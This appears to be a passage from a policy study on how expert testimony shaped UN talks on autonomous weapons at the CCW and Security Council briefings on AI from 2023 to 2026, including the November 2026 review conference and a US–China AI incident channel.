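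Both men held the office of special rapporteur, which is an independent expert role, so both were giving expert testimony. The changes between 2010 and 2013 were mostly outside the forum. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012, the Pentagon published its first policy on autonomous weapons the same week, and campaigners launched the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Heyns spoke to governments that already knew of the problem, and campaigners could follow up with each delegation afterwards. The comparison suggests that testimony needs a campaign behind it, though two reports are too few to be sure.

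Heyns probably influenced the agenda, at least by making the discussion happen sooner. But the move to Geneva's arms control talks put his cause at a disadvantage. The Human Rights Council can decide by majority vote, whereas the CCW's consensus rule gave a veto to every state developing the weapons.

### Scientists who disagreed

Parties to the CCW held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Each lasted most of a week, and invited specialists spoke to delegates about technology, law, ethics and military operations. Few governments had a settled position, which, according to Haas's theory, made it easier for experts to influence them.

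Unlike the eye doctors, the scientists disagreed about what the danger was. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who had helped to found a committee of academics on the subject, argued that machines could not reliably tell fighters from civilians, and could not judge whether the military value of an attack justified the harm to bystanders. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, debated him at the 2014 meeting. Arkin pointed out that soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and exhaustion. He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is certain of the target. If future machines obeyed the laws of war better than people do, he reasoned, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. He therefore preferred a moratorium, which governments could lift if the machines proved good enough.

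Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, addressed the delegates in 2015. He worried less that the weapons would fail than that a small group could use them to kill on a scale that once took an army. An attack by a thousand ordinary drones needs roughly a thousand pilots, but a few people can launch a thousand drones that choose their own targets.

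As autonomous weapons improve, Sharkey's argument gets weaker and Russell's gets stronger. But Russell's argument has a drawback, because the feature that alarmed him, that a few people could use great force, is also what an army short of soldiers wants. Lederberg's warning about designed viruses had the same drawback.

Delegates in Geneva could thus find scientific support for almost any policy. At the 2018 talks, the United States submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons, such as more precise attacks, and its reasoning resembled Arkin's. There is no sign that he was the source, and American officers had long said similar things about guided bombs. Still, a government that opposed a ban could cite a respected roboticist, and supporters of a ban could not say that experts were united.

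### Letters, a film and a pledge

Scientists also tried to influence the talks from outside. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. Arkin therefore seems to have held a minority view, although the letter is not a measure of opinion in the field because it attracted people who already agreed with it.

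In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, published a letter asking the CCW to act quickly. The CCW's new formal body on autonomous weapons, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), was due to meet for the first time that day, but the UN had cancelled the session because some governments had not paid their contributions.

The group finally met in November 2017. Campaigners showed delegates *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to hunt down students and politicians. Russell appears at the end and says the technology already exists in separate pieces. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy, objected that the film ignored likely defences and that governments had little reason to mass-produce such drones for terrorists to obtain. Russell and three colleagues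 answered that they knew of no effective defence against a large swarm.

Millions of people watched the film online, but no government is known to have changed its position because of it. It may even have distracted delegates, because it is mainly about assassination and terrorism, while they were discussing how armies should use weapons in war.

In July 2018 more than 160 companies and organisations and over 2,000 individuals promised not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Under the cheap-talk model, such a promise should be more persuasive than a letter because signatories give up business. But most signatories had no military customers, so they gave up little, and nobody could enforce the promise. Google DeepMind signed it, and in February 2025 Google removed a separate promise not to build weapons from its AI principles.

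### Principles and votes

The GGE agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's members then endorsed the list by consensus. Under the principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This matches a concern that experts and campaigners had raised. But no government had claimed that machines should be held responsible for war crimes, so none conceded anything by agreeing.

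After that the group made slow progress. In 2023 governments told it to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Delegates could draft parts of an agreement but could not assume that it would be a treaty.

Supporters of a treaty also went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The table shows the votes on the Assembly's resolutions about autonomous weapons.

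| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

In 2026, 163 states supported the resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These majorities do not measure support for a treaty. The first resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York. The United States voted for both while opposing a treaty. Support for the resolutions also hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, so the votes provide no evidence that another two years of briefings persuaded any more governments.

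The United States made the largest change in the table, in the opposite direction from what most of the experts wanted. Donald Trump returned to the presidency between the 2024 and 2025 votes, and domestic politics explain the change much better than anything delegates heard in Geneva or New York.

### Two ideas that entered state texts

Experts had little effect on American votes but more on the vocabulary of the talks. Article 36, a small British organisation that works on weapons law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 asked what would count as control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, with no idea what the machine has found, has control only in name. Article 36 later set out what meaningful control requires, including predictable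 technology, enough information about the target and its surroundings, and time for a person to intervene.

Several governments used the phrase "meaningful human control" at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, and it soon became the most common way to describe what a treaty should protect. This match between testimony and state texts is much better evidence of influence than the matches in the Security Council's resolutions on women, because the phrase was new and distinctive, its source is known, and governments adopted it only after Article 36 had published it.

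The United States never accepted the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's 2012 policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A low level might be appropriate in some circumstances, and a commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon that nobody can recall, whereas "control" suggests that a person can still intervene. By 2025 the GGE chair's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control" and dropped "meaningful". Governments with opposite policies could accept this compromise because they could still interpret it differently.

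The other idea came from the Red Cross, which recommended in May 2021 that governments prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It would prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and all weapons designed or used to target people. For the rest, it proposed human supervision and limits on the kinds of target, how long and over how large an area a weapon could operate, and its use near civilians.

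In 2022 France, Germany and several other European states also proposed a two-part scheme, but theirs would prohibit only weapons that operated completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. Few armies want weapons that their own commanders cannot direct, so they would give up very little under this prohibition. The Red Cross's version would prohibit drones that pick out and attack soldiers, which several armies want.

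It's also uncertain how much of the structure came from the Red Cross. Stop Killer Robots had already proposed a mixture of prohibitions and positive obligations, and French and German diplomats had been working on their own outline. The Red Cross may mainly have lent its authority to an existing idea. That would still be useful, because a delegate can quote the Red Cross, as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, more safely than a campaign group.

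### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years and can use it to launch negotiations on a new protocol. Support for a treaty had grown before the seventh conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 countries, that the chair's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research.

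The group's last session before the conference was less encouraging. On the day it ended, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition was putting any agreement in doubt. The session produced a non-binding text. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) presented it as a breakthrough, but in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) called it heavily watered down.

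Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to start negotiations on a binding treaty and finish them within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The Red Cross had asked for the same timetable. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo backed the Red Cross's call.

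Russia held up the conference on the first morning by objecting to the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, had reported the day before that diplomats expected it to challenge the custom of letting observer organisations speak. Russia kept observers out, including the European Union, and delegates carried on in informal sessions to get around its veto, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The Red Cross and campaign groups normally take part in the CCW as observers too, so the dispute was partly about whether governments should hear testimony at all. Russia was more likely motivated by a quarrel with the EU and a wish to waste time than by fear of the experts' arguments.

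The United States then proposed five more years of talks about voluntary guidelines. According to the legal news service Jurist, American delegates preferred non-binding norms, while the Russians maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Both governments could accept all of the scientists' warnings about the technology and still reject a treaty.

Halfway through the week, supporters of a treaty seemed to have a large majority. The campaign Stop Killer Robots titled its count *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, while Jurist described the 98 states slightly more cautiously, as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Jurist's wording is safer, since a government can be open to negotiations without wanting them. If all 98 belonged to the CCW, they made up about 77% of its 128 members, enough to win a vote under a two-thirds rule.

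Løvold followed the drafting from hour to hour. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account relies on informal conversations in the corridors. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets. "Consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, delegates in a closed meeting considered a new plan for a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.

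The majority made a series of concessions during the night. They first replaced the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, which delegates would presume to be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

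Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that delegates had settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Under the final decision, the Group of Governmental Experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will not decide whether to make it binding until it has been drafted.

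A Brazilian diplomat told Politico, in an interview that Stanciuc cites, that supporters of a treaty conceded so much because they feared leaving with nothing. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. If so, no speech in Geneva that week could have changed the outcome, and an expert would have had to persuade someone in Moscow months earlier.

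### Progress or failure?

Jurist reports that the Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward" and argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, also praised the result but acknowledged that people could take a more pessimistic view, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

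The Red Cross disagreed, regretting in its statement that governments had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Campaigners were blunter, and one told NPR that the deal was a "nothing burger". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk about the issue for a fourteenth year.

The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023. Delegates previously had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they have to elaborate the instrument itself, so they should end up with a complete text. Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which states may use under regulation, so the president still sees the task in two parts. But Russia had the wording for that two-part idea removed from the decision. Like the old mandate, the new one leaves the nature of the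 instrument open.

The Red Cross and the campaigners cared most about whether states would accept new legal obligations, and they are right that the conference achieved nothing on that question. The Swiss are also right that a vetoed proposal would have achieved less.

### Whose positions changed

At the first expert meeting in 2014, only five states called for a ban on autonomous weapons. About 30 did by 2020, and 98 supported or were open to a binding instrument by November 2026. These numbers don't measure quite the same thing, because a binding instrument could leave most autonomous weapons legal. Some of the growth comes from campaigners asking for less. Even so, dozens of governments that had no policy on the subject in 2013 now have one that resembles what the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots proposed.

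Experts and campaigners probably caused a good part of that change. Many of these governments have small foreign ministries and no autonomous weapons programmes, so they had little reason to study the subject unless someone raised it. The campaign's members gave them briefings, draft language and advice for years. This is much as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict, except that the help often seems to have created positions as well as strengthened them.

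Scientists also worked outside public testimony, and they were sometimes more effective at home. Belgian AI researchers published an open letter in December 2017, and in July 2018 the Belgian parliament asked its government to support a ban. In 2026 Belgium was one of the seven countries that pressed for negotiations. Nobody has yet traced how much the letter contributed, but this sequence is more promising evidence of influence than anything that followed *Slaughterbots*.

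The main military powers have barely moved towards a treaty. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules at the conference. France wanted a partly binding document, and Germany an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Both went further than the other large arms producers, but neither asked for what the Red Cross wanted.

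China is less of an exception than it seems. In 2018 it said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them, but it defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. The conditions included that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and that it could learn and expand its abilities in unexpected ways. Any army would find such a weapon alarming, so China gave up almost nothing by offering to ban its use.

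The pattern fits the threshold rule. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish an attack alone still works when the link fails. Giving up that ability would put an army at a serious disadvantage. It would also be hard to know whether a rival had done the same, because two drones that look identical may differ only in their software, which could be changed after an inspection. C is therefore high and q is low. Campaigners reply that governments accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and the Biological Weapons Convention, although neither provides for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward example, though, because the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it.

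### What armies did

Some people cite the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 of November 2012 as proof that warnings about autonomous weapons changed conduct. The directive requires the armed forces to test such weapons rigorously and senior officials to review certain kinds before development and again before use. These requirements suggest that the department took human control seriously.

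But the directive came before any expert addressed the CCW on the subject. The Pentagon issued it two days after Human Rights Watch published its call for a ban, and officials had been working on it long before that. Officials' own worries about accidents explain it better. The directive bans no category of weapon and lets officials waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, after nearly nine years of CCW meetings, it kept the standard of appropriate human judgement and did not adopt "meaningful human control".

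American policy has since focused on speed. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that two months later officials were still setting deadlines to fully establish it. Congress was considering at least some safeguards, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026). If these pass, Congress will have adopted safeguards on autonomous weapons, which the CCW has not done.

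It is harder to tell how far armies already use autonomous weapons. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had killed someone that way. Since the 1990s, Israel has sold a weapon that finds and strikes radars by itself. According to ABC News, activists said at the time of the 2026 conference that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not widely used. NPR describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still controlling them from far away.

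Commanders have practical reasons to keep the human control that remains. They do not want weapons that hit their own troops or waste ammunition, and reliable target recognition has been difficult to build. A supporter of the campaign might instead see that control as a success, possibly because 13 years of argument have made a fully autonomous attack look shameful. Stigma may be part of why commanders hold back, but the practical reasons are a simpler explanation. If human control disappears quickly once the technology is good enough, that will suggest that stigma was never the main restraint.

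### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that governments serious about limits will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. They have done so twice before, after the CCW disappointed them.

In May 1996 the CCW's member states tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. They negotiated it outside the UN, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed in December 1997. States also went outside the CCW to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway started its own, and 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

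Expert evidence made a visible difference in the cluster munition talks. The British government wanted to keep a modern type, the M85, whose small bombs were meant to destroy themselves if they failed to explode on impact. Its makers put the failure rate at about 1%. Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, and Norwegian military researchers examined the remains of M85s that Israel had used in Lebanon in 2006 and found a rate of about 10%. Anyone who doubted this could inspect the unexploded bombs. Near the end of the Dublin conference, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions. Campaigning at home and pressure from allies also mattered, but the finding had removed the government's best argument for an exemption.

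Both treaties affected behavior, including that of some countries that did not join. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States, which joined neither treaty, largely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991. Textron, the last US maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016, when orders were falling and the weapons had become controversial. A treaty can therefore make a weapon harder to sell and more embarrassing to use even if the main powers have not joined it.

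The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of that restraint. Russia has used both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines there on a large scale. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the landmine treaty. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, and it has also moved, along with four other countries, to leave the landmine treaty.

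An independent treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have a weaker effect than the treaties on mines and cluster bombs. Governments can count mines and cluster bombs and blow them up in front of witnesses, but the same drone can be legal or illegal depending on its software. By the 1990s, doctors had also treated thousands of mine victims, while experts on autonomous weapons are still mostly describing future victims. Autonomous weapons are also spreading more easily. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some are already easy to buy or build, even for criminal groups, which would not sign a treaty.

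The case for negotiating without consensus is that a majority of states could agree on real prohibitions within a year or two, including a ban on targeting people, which a consensus text is unlikely to contain. Companies, banks and cautious allies might respect these prohibitions even if Russia and the United States did not. The new mandate makes this harder in the short run, because hesitant governments can now reasonably say they prefer to wait until the GGE finishes in 2028.

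## Briefings on AI to the UN Security Council, 2023 to 2026

The UN Security Council can act much faster than a treaty conference. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted resolution 1373, which required every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime. No government had to sign or ratify anything. In principle, the Council could use the same power to require governments to test advanced AI systems or report AI incidents.

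The Council held high-level sessions on AI in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. Nine outside experts gave ten briefings across these sessions. The Council also debated technology and conflict in November 2026. It does not appear to have adopted any decision on AI itself.

### What the experts asked for

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke first in July 2023. He compared AI companies to engineers who build engines without understanding combustion, according to the official record (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023). He asked governments to develop ways of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and hidden flaws. He argued that companies know far more about their systems than governments do, so governments must be able to run their own tests to hold companies to account.

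Clark's request was modest, because many governments already agreed with it. He pointed out that policies in the European Union, China and the United States relied on testing, as did the British plans for a summit that autumn. When Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it did what Clark had recommended, but in April, three months before he spoke, it had already set up the taskforce that became the institute.

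The other briefer, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked the Council to consider creating a working group on AI. He thought experts would agree on scientific questions more easily than diplomats, and could then advise members. He also wanted people to keep effective control of weapons that use AI, and to make every final decision about using nuclear weapons.

The American government chose more optimistic speakers for the December 2024 briefing. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, according to the meeting record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2024). He proposed that countries jointly train a free AI model on cultural material from around the world and harmonise their rules to avoid hindering open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Fei-Fei Li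 of Stanford University asked for large public investments in AI and an international research institute that would pool countries' resources.

In September 2025, South Korea invited Yoshua Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi to brief the Council. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio warned that some AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years, and that humanity could irreversibly lose control of them. He called for international "red lines", more research on safe AI, and technology that would let countries verify each other's compliance. Choi wanted smaller models that need less data, and shared computing power for countries that cannot afford their own.

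The Council heard very different assessments of AI's dangers in sessions nine months apart. AI improved in that time, but the difference came mostly from a change of host, because LeCun and Bengio had disagreed for years about whether people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. LeCun expected such machines within a decade or two and thought they would remain under human control.

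The briefers in September 2026 agreed more with each other, at least about reporting incidents. Xinhua reports that Sam Altman asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share emerging threats. Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests and ways to verify that states keep their commitments. Clément Delangue suggested making companies share the full records of what their AI agents do. Bengio also called for governments to license the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc.

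Delangue disagreed with the others about tone. He cautioned against science-fiction imagery and said fear should not drive decisions about AI. He thought the greatest danger was that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI while everyone else went without, and he recommended more open-source tools.

### Which requests members repeated

Some Council members clearly listened to the experts. In July 2023, Switzerland's ambassador credited Clark with making the case for a common framework and quoted Zeng's remark that AI "should never, ever pretend to be human". In September 2025, Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, finished her statement and then added a reply to Bengio's points about transparency and trust between countries. That reply is better evidence of attention than similar wording in a prepared speech. But she had worked as a lawyer on data protection and said the subject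 was close to her heart, so Bengio did not have to persuade her.

Members were less interested in the experts' more specific proposals. China's ambassador said in 2023 that governments should strengthen the evaluation of AI throughout its life cycle, which sounds like Clark's request. But Clark had cited China's rules as an example of a policy that relied on testing, so the ambassador was probably describing what his government already intended to do. He did not endorse the working group that the Chinese scientist had proposed, and suggested only that the Council could study the effects of AI on conflicts. The UN's account of the meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, mentions no member that supported the group.

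In December 2024, none of the five permanent members took up LeCun's proposal for a jointly trained model or Li's proposal for a research institute. Several countries asked for wider access to AI, which both experts favoured, but developing countries had asked for that since the first session. South Korea's representative voiced concern that AI could escape human control, although LeCun had just told the Council that it would not. South Korea then invited Bengio for the following September. It looks more like South Korea chose an expert who shared its concern than that it got the concern from him.

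In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Zeng had urged in his briefing sixteen months earlier. The American and Chinese speakers both reminded the Council of this in December. But Secretary-General Guterres had asked for the same thing at the July 2023 session before Zeng spoke, and the United States had already adopted the rule for its own forces in 2022. China's willingness to affirm it jointly with the United States was new. Chinese scientists may have encouraged that at home, but no public evidence links it to the Council session.

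The UN's meeting summaries can make governments seem more convinced than they were. In 2023, Mozambique's representative said that countries should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. The UN's summary instead describes him as noting the "credible evidence" of a real risk, and therefore the need for an agreement. A researcher who relied on the summary would wrongly count Mozambique as already persuaded.

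### What the Council adopted

The table sets the main requests against the responses and any text that followed.

| Session and host | Main requests | Response from members | Text that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, United Kingdom | Government testing of AI; a Council working group; human control of weapons | Broad support for human control; little interest in a working group | Presidential statement on science in general, 15 months later |
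| December 2024, United States | A shared open model; freedom for open-source AI; an international research institute | Support for wider access; no permanent member backed the model or the institute | No Council text on AI |
| September 2025, South Korea | Red lines; verification; safety research; shared computing power | Slovenia asked for regular briefings on AI | Joint statement by four members, outside the Council's formal texts |
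| September 2026, France | Incident reporting; common tests; a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; licensing | Britain backed common global standards; the United States rejected new global governance | No known Council text on AI |

The presidential statement of 21 October 2024 is the closest the Council has come to a decision on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it as the only presidential statement among the Council's documents on the subject up to August 2025. But the statement dealt with science, technology and innovation in general. The Council promised only that members would consider scientific advances more systematically, and gave no instructions to governments or companies.

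Switzerland wrote the statement, and its ambassador had cited both briefers in 2023. Their testimony may have encouraged the Swiss, but the government had already been working on the subject for years. At the same 2023 session, the representative of the United Arab Emirates recalled that five years earlier the two countries had proposed what became a UN panel on digital cooperation. A Swiss university was also already developing an AI tool for the UN's crisis centre.

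The next text came from Slovenia, which issued a joint statement on AI with Denmark, France and Greece on 31 December 2025, as its two-year Council term ended, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The statement recognised both the potential of AI and the risks of using it irresponsibly. Four of the Council's fifteen members supported it, and it did not commit any other state.

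AI is more likely to enter the Council's texts through subjects on which members already act. The terrorism statement of September 2026, which included disputed language on technology, was due to be the Council's first on terrorism in five years, according to Global Issues. All fifteen members accept that terrorism is the Council's business, but they have never agreed that AI is. Russia objected to a role for the Council in 2023 and 2024, and the United States opposed global governance of AI in 2025 and 2026. At every session, therefore, at least one permanent member was unwilling to act, so the lack of a decision is weak evidence of how many other governments the experts convinced.

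### How the main powers' positions changed

The United States changed its position the most. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the session and said Council members should use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Nine months later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

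Between the two speeches, Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, and the new administration had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the September speech as a sharper break than Paris, where officials had not explicitly rejected global governance. It also contrasts the speech with American positions during Trump's first term. His government had endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, so Trump's presidency does not fully explain the change. By 2025 AI was much more valuable and competition with China was more intense, so the United States had more to lose by accepting any shared limit.

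No expert had asked the Council for this change. LeCun had argued against rules that would hinder open-source AI, but he had also proposed international cooperation on a common model and common regulation. Later testimony did not reverse the change. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios repeated that the United States "totally" rejected global governance, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation reports that in September, after the heads of three American companies had asked the Council for common standards or better disclosure, he warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Few witnesses could have better access to Washington than Altman and Amodei, yet they did not change their government's position on this point.

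Britain moved towards what most of the experts wanted. In July 2023 its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, described the benefits of AI at length and listed four broad principles, including that it should be "safe and predictable by design". In December 2024 the British representative focused on opportunities and on help for poorer countries. In September 2025 the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council that superintelligence was on the horizon, but mainly proposed building resilience. A year later Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

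Labour was in power for the last three of these speeches, so a change of party cannot explain the shift since 2024. Experts probably account for part of it. But Britain has its own institute of AI researchers, and it hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that Bengio chairs. British ministers therefore heard from him and his colleagues through advice and written reports long before the New York meeting. Miliband would also have arrived with a policy on the G20 already agreed at home, so that day's briefings may have affected his presentation of the policy more than its content.

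China's main demands hardly changed. In 2023 its ambassador supported a central role for the UN and condemned "exclusive small clubs" that restrict other countries' access to technology. His successor, Fu Cong, said much the same in December 2024. In September 2026 Fu warned against forcing countries to choose sides and called for the promotion of open-source models. LeCun and Delangue had both argued for open-source AI before the Council, but China had a more obvious reason to favour it than their testimony, since Chinese companies make many of the leading open models and American export controls limit their access to chips.

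Russia opposed the Council's involvement from the beginning. In 2023 its representative questioned whether AI was within the Council's purview and suggested that specialists discuss it for several years, according to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023). In December 2024 the Russian ambassador said the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI, and that talks on its military uses belonged in forums such as the CCW's expert group in Geneva. Russia then resisted negotiations in Geneva too, so its concern about duplicating work there looks partly like a way to avoid limits in any forum.

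Like Russia, Brazil preferred another forum. It said in 2023 that the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, was better suited to long-term talks on AI, and that it was premature to treat a mostly civilian technology as a security problem. Members were still divided in 2025 over whether governance should be central or national, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The experts could supply facts about AI, but these disputes were about which governments should have power over it.

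### The US–China channel for AI incidents

An agreement between China and the United States on a channel for AI incidents was announced three days after the session of 23 September 2026. It matches the testimony more closely than any other later decision, but the briefings cannot have led to the American proposal, which was already public.

An earlier Council session is also an unlikely source, because none of the briefers in 2023, 2024 or 2025 had asked for an incident channel. Diplomats did not need an AI expert to suggest such a channel, since they had better-known precedents, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and their 1971 agreement to notify each other of nuclear accidents.

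Experts could still have mattered in other ways, given these dates. Earlier warnings from scientists and company heads may have helped persuade American officials to make the proposal. But that summer's AI incidents could also have prompted the proposal, the Council session and the agreement.

The session may also have helped China to accept. Fu Cong heard the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic say publicly that their own industry could lose control of its systems, which may have made an American offer to share information look more sincere. But a three-day gap left little time for this to have much effect. Officials from rival governments usually have to settle the wording of an agreement and get their leaders' approval before announcing it, and they had probably done most of that work before the session.

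Suppose, generously, that the briefing raised the chance of an agreement that week from 80% to 90% (both figures are invented for illustration). In 100 such weeks, about 90 would end in agreement, and 80 of those agreements would have happened without the briefing. The briefing would have made the difference in only one of every nine agreements. A stronger claim would need evidence that, before 23 September, the talks were likely to fail.

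The deal's content also differs from what the experts requested. They wanted reporting that would serve many countries, with common definitions or standards, and the Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal between two countries. Kratsios could reject global governance on Wednesday while his colleagues finished the deal because it created no international authority over American companies, so its cost C in the threshold rule was low. The deal could also give each government a little more information about its rival, and a limit on AI would eventually require such information.

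If drafts from before and after 23 September became public, researchers could check whether negotiators had added anything distinctive from the briefings, such as Altman's proposal to classify incidents as well as report them. A Chinese official might also recall when Beijing decided to accept. Without such evidence, the most likely explanation is that the two governments were already close to an agreement, and that the session had at most a small effect on its timing or presentation.

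### Whether the sessions are worth holding

Supporters of expert testimony can argue that it puts speakers' positions on the public record. Altman told governments that companies should not build AI systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe. Legislators and journalists can now hold OpenAI to that standard each time it releases a model. Altman is not bound by the statement, but acting against it would now be more embarrassing.

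The sessions also give smaller countries access to people they would rarely meet otherwise. Ten of the Council's fifteen members are elected for two-year terms, and few of them could expect a private meeting with the head of a leading AI company. This access could matter to a government like Mozambique's, which made its support for a treaty conditional on credible evidence. But delegates have little chance to question speakers whose claims they doubt, which limits what their governments can learn.

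A third argument is that a session can start a process that matters later, but these processes had usually begun before the experts spoke. At the July 2023 session, Guterres announced the advisory body that led to the UN's scientific panel before either expert testified. Slovenia's joint statement supports the argument better, because it came three months after the country's president replied to Bengio in the chamber, but it had only four supporters.

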